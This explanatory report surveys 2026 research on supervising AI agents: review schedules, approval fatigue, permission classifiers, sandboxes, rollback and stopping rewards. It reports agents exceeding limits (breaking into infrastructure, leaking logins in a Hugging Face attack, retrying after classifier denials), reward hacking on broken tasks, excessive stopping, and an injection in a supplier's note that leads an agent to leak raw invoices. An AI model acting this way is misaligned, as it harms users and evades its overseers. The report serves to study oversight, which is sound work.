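The nine extra reviews therefore prevent about 32 bad steps, so they are worth having if a review costs less than the harm from 3.6 bad steps. A bad step may waste a few pence of computing if the agent drafts text, but it could cost thousands of pounds if the agent pays invoices.

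The sum changes if the agent has to redo the whole stretch after a failed review. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a general formula for this case. In its simplest form, the total work needed for 100 good steps is

$$W(k) = 100 \times \frac{k+c}{k} \times 0.99^{-k},$$

where $c$ is the cost of one review, measured in steps. The last factor is the average number of attempts before a stretch passes.

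| Review interval | Bad steps per 100 | Total work if a review costs 1 step | Total work if a review costs 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 4 | 122 | 287 |
| Every 33 steps | 14 | 144 | 207 |
| Every 100 steps | 37 | 276 | 317 |

The best interval between reviews grows roughly with the square root of the time a review takes. Engineers use the same rule to decide how often a long computation should save its state. The rule assumes that a review takes the same time however much work it covers. If reading 100 steps takes ten times as long as reading 10, reviewing less often saves no time, and it is best to check every step.

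A fixed schedule of checks also doesn't account for differences between steps. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), checking is worthwhile only when the risk of error exceeds a threshold, and that threshold is lower when a missed error would do more harm. An agent about to delete a database should therefore stop for a check even if it had one two steps ago.

Other AI models can do some of the checking cheaply. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that adding a separate AI critic raised accuracy on one benchmark by 9.5 percentage points and increased total cost by 13 to 25 per cent. The best setup in which the agent checked its own work gained 6 points and cost more. Critics also did better when they examined the agent's changes than when they read the record of how it made them, which supports the way Sumner set up his reviewers for Bun.

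### What people approve

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the major agent platforms have converged on one basic design, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action and continues only after a person's explicit, recorded decision. Anthropic and Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of this design.

In its February study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that experienced users used automatic approval more but also interrupted more, and interpreted this as a change in how people supervise agents, not a loss of supervision. The reasons for the interruptions make that interpretation less certain. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent), and in another 17 per cent of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified only 0.8 per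 cent of tool uses as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of almost a million.

Newer figures are more worrying. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

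An AI classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode and made it the default for most individual and team users in August. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts. However, he notes that it still misses 11 per cent and wants more independent confirmation.

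Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits for approval, perhaps because a plan gives them something to think about. Some of those rejections will reflect users' tastes rather than concerns about safety.

A careless reviewer can undo the benefit of frequent checks. A reviewer who checks every 10 steps, but has only the testers' 13.6 per cent chance of catching an error each time, finds it on average about 68 steps after the agent makes it. A reviewer who checks every 100 steps, with a 90 per cent chance each time, finds it after about 61 steps.

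This suggests asking people to approve fewer, more important actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports the idea with a model in which each request tires the reviewer, so sending more actions for approval can make the system less safe. An experiment with real people gives the idea less support. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

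| How the system handled permission | Average number of prompts | Actions beyond the task that it or the participant blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18 | 60 per cent |
| A model approved safe actions and referred the rest | 10 | 54 per cent |
| The participant set standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 40 per cent |

The model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who still approved nearly half of them. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The standing rules did worst because participants mostly chose "ask me" (114 of 140 rules) and then said yes when asked. Yan did not randomly assign everyone in that group. Not every excessive action was harmful, either. One was a phone call to confirm a flight, which most people in all three groups approved.

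### When each step looks harmless

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a violation that spans several steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request gives the reviewer a reason to refuse.

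In the study, 80 volunteers judged such requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55 per cent of the unsafe ones. With a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5 per cent, and with a sentence that stated the combined effect ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"), 24.2 per cent. The difference between the log and the sentence could be due to chance. With either one, people took about 33 to 39 seconds per decision, at least twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, and refused legitimate requests slightly more often.

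These reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because half the requests they saw were unsafe. In everyday use, where nearly every request is fine, a good prompt would have to hold people's attention for much longer.

### Narrow permissions

Permission limits work even when nobody is paying attention. Willison prefers this approach and wants to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm.

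Limits on what an agent can do are hard to draw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. In 77 of them, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the commands an agent could run directly. Filters on those commands also failed, because they checked the wording instead of the effect. A rule against the usual delete command does not stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. Sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain files, sometimes blocked legitimate work and so encouraged users to switch them off.

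*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. In auto mode, Claude does this until the classifier has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session, and then the user has to approve actions by hand. If a dangerous action had an independent 11 per cent chance of getting past the classifier on each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through about 30 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent and many alternatives are safe, but a limit on retries matters more when an agent is persistent.

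### Undoing the damage

Users permanently lost some or all of their data in 40 per cent of the incidents whose outcome Zhong and colleagues knew. The researchers built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and saves snapshots as the agent works. In eight of 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, the agents noticed the effect and reversed it. They did not reverse it in the other three, where the change seemed to fit the goal, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time with or without the system, and interrupted the user less with it.

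Restoring an agent's files cannot recall an email it has sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which may be permanent. Operators can't rely on a tool's own label to know which actions are reversible. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 agent tools. They could compare 481 of these ratings with the tools' built-in labels, and 118 disagreed.

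*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how restoring files and clearing the context work together, using GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. The system lets a stuck agent return to an earlier point, with its files and context as they were then, plus a note about what went wrong.

| What happens when the agent gets stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carries on | 62.2 per cent |
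| It gets back its earlier files and context, with a note | 87.8 per cent |
| It gets back its files, with a note, but keeps its full context | 65.9 per cent |
| It gets back its earlier context, with a note, but the files stay changed | 43.9 per cent |
| It gets back its files and context, without a note | 51.2 per cent |

Clearing the context without restoring the files was worse than carrying on, probably because the agent had no record of the changes it had already made. This limits how much a fresh context can help with self-conditioning. Without a note, the agent was also more likely to repeat its mistake. In these tasks, a checker told the agent which requirement it had failed. Without that feedback, an agent that has made a silent error has no reason to go back.

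### Undoing an agent's changes to itself

In a system like OpenClaw, memory and instructions are ordinary text files, so an operator could hold the agent's edits to them for review in the same way and keep every earlier version. Those versions might have shown who wrote the combative lines in MJ Rathbun's identity file.

Deleting a bad entry is not enough if the agent has already built on it. In the earlier example of the fraudulent bank account, the false number spread from an email to the supplier's record and the payment schedule. Hossain and colleagues' software has a way to trace this. It records the sources $\mathcal{L}$ of every file, and when an agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the new file inherits all their sources:

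$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k).$$

An operator who discovers the fraud could then list everything derived from the email. The rule deliberately overcounts, since the agent may have read a file without using it. After a long session, almost every note might count as derived from almost every document, and the list would be too long to help.

Reviewing entries when the agent saves them also misses those that become harmful later. Ash's memory, for example, contained a link to a document that a researcher later changed. Operators therefore need to test the agent's behaviour after updates as well as read the edits. Nobody can read changes to a model's weights line by line, so the main options for those are testing and keeping an older copy.

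### Permission to stop

Approvals, permissions and undoing don't remove an agent's reason to go out of bounds. In its summary of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when they run with the harness and standing instructions from its public products.

That is a very large effect, but OpenAI gives only the ratio, not the two rates, and "can drop" may describe the best result instead of the typical one. OpenAI also attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex in another. In its technical report, OpenAI says it compared the harness with the lightweight, generic prompts it uses for research models, so an ordinary customer's starting point might be less risky.

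A hundredfold drop in the tendency might also reduce the harm by much less than a hundredfold. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. But a single agent found the working logins and posted them for all the others.

OpenAI also plans to use new graders in training that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the earlier example of a broken task with 1,000 attempts, only the 10 that got around a restriction earned a reward. If another 100 attempts reported that the task was impossible and earned the same reward, honest reports would make up 100 of the 110 rewarded attempts.

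The size of the reward for stopping matters when the grader can't distinguish an impossible task from a hard one. If success scores 1 and stopping scores $r$, an agent that maximises its expected score will stop whenever it estimates its chance of success at less than $r$. If $r$ is 0.3, it will abandon tasks that it could solve a quarter of the time. If $r$ is 0.01, it will rarely give up too soon, but it will prefer cheating to stopping whenever the cheating has more than a 1 per cent chance of going unnoticed. Developers can avoid this trade-off by using tasks they have deliberately made impossible, but nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks are impossible.

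Anthropic's security tests, described earlier, showed the benefit of letting an agent quit, but Anthropic employees found that the version of Mythos 5 trained to accept failure was less usable. In ordinary use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not be asking at the right moments.

OpenAI now has a stopping rule for its staff as well. When its monitoring system raises an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This gives an error less time to spread, provided the monitor detects it.

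### When a problem is nobody's job

In a team of agents, a danger can fall outside every member's assigned task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. The team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the result showed how the team weighed missed cases against money.

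With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator could not have predicted either result from the other, or from tests of a single agent.

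The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Compared with single agents, teams ran the finished program on real data less often, found fewer dangerous failures, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across all models, the single agents' average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 when the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The adjustment shows that the behaviours and the gap are correlated, but it can't prove that one caused the other, and the correlation was weaker for the news recommender.

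Extra reviewers did not reliably help, even when told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. Appointing this safety lead made the team test and repair more. The document did not increase testing or repairs, and seems to have worked by making each agent's own decisions more cautious.

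On the news task, the combination brought every model close to its single-agent result except Opus 4.6, which was still 8 points behind. The study covers only Claude models, and its main tasks forced a choice between safety and cost. Where the two goals are compatible, a team with no agent responsible for safety might do less harm, or it might just take longer to notice that no agent was responsible.
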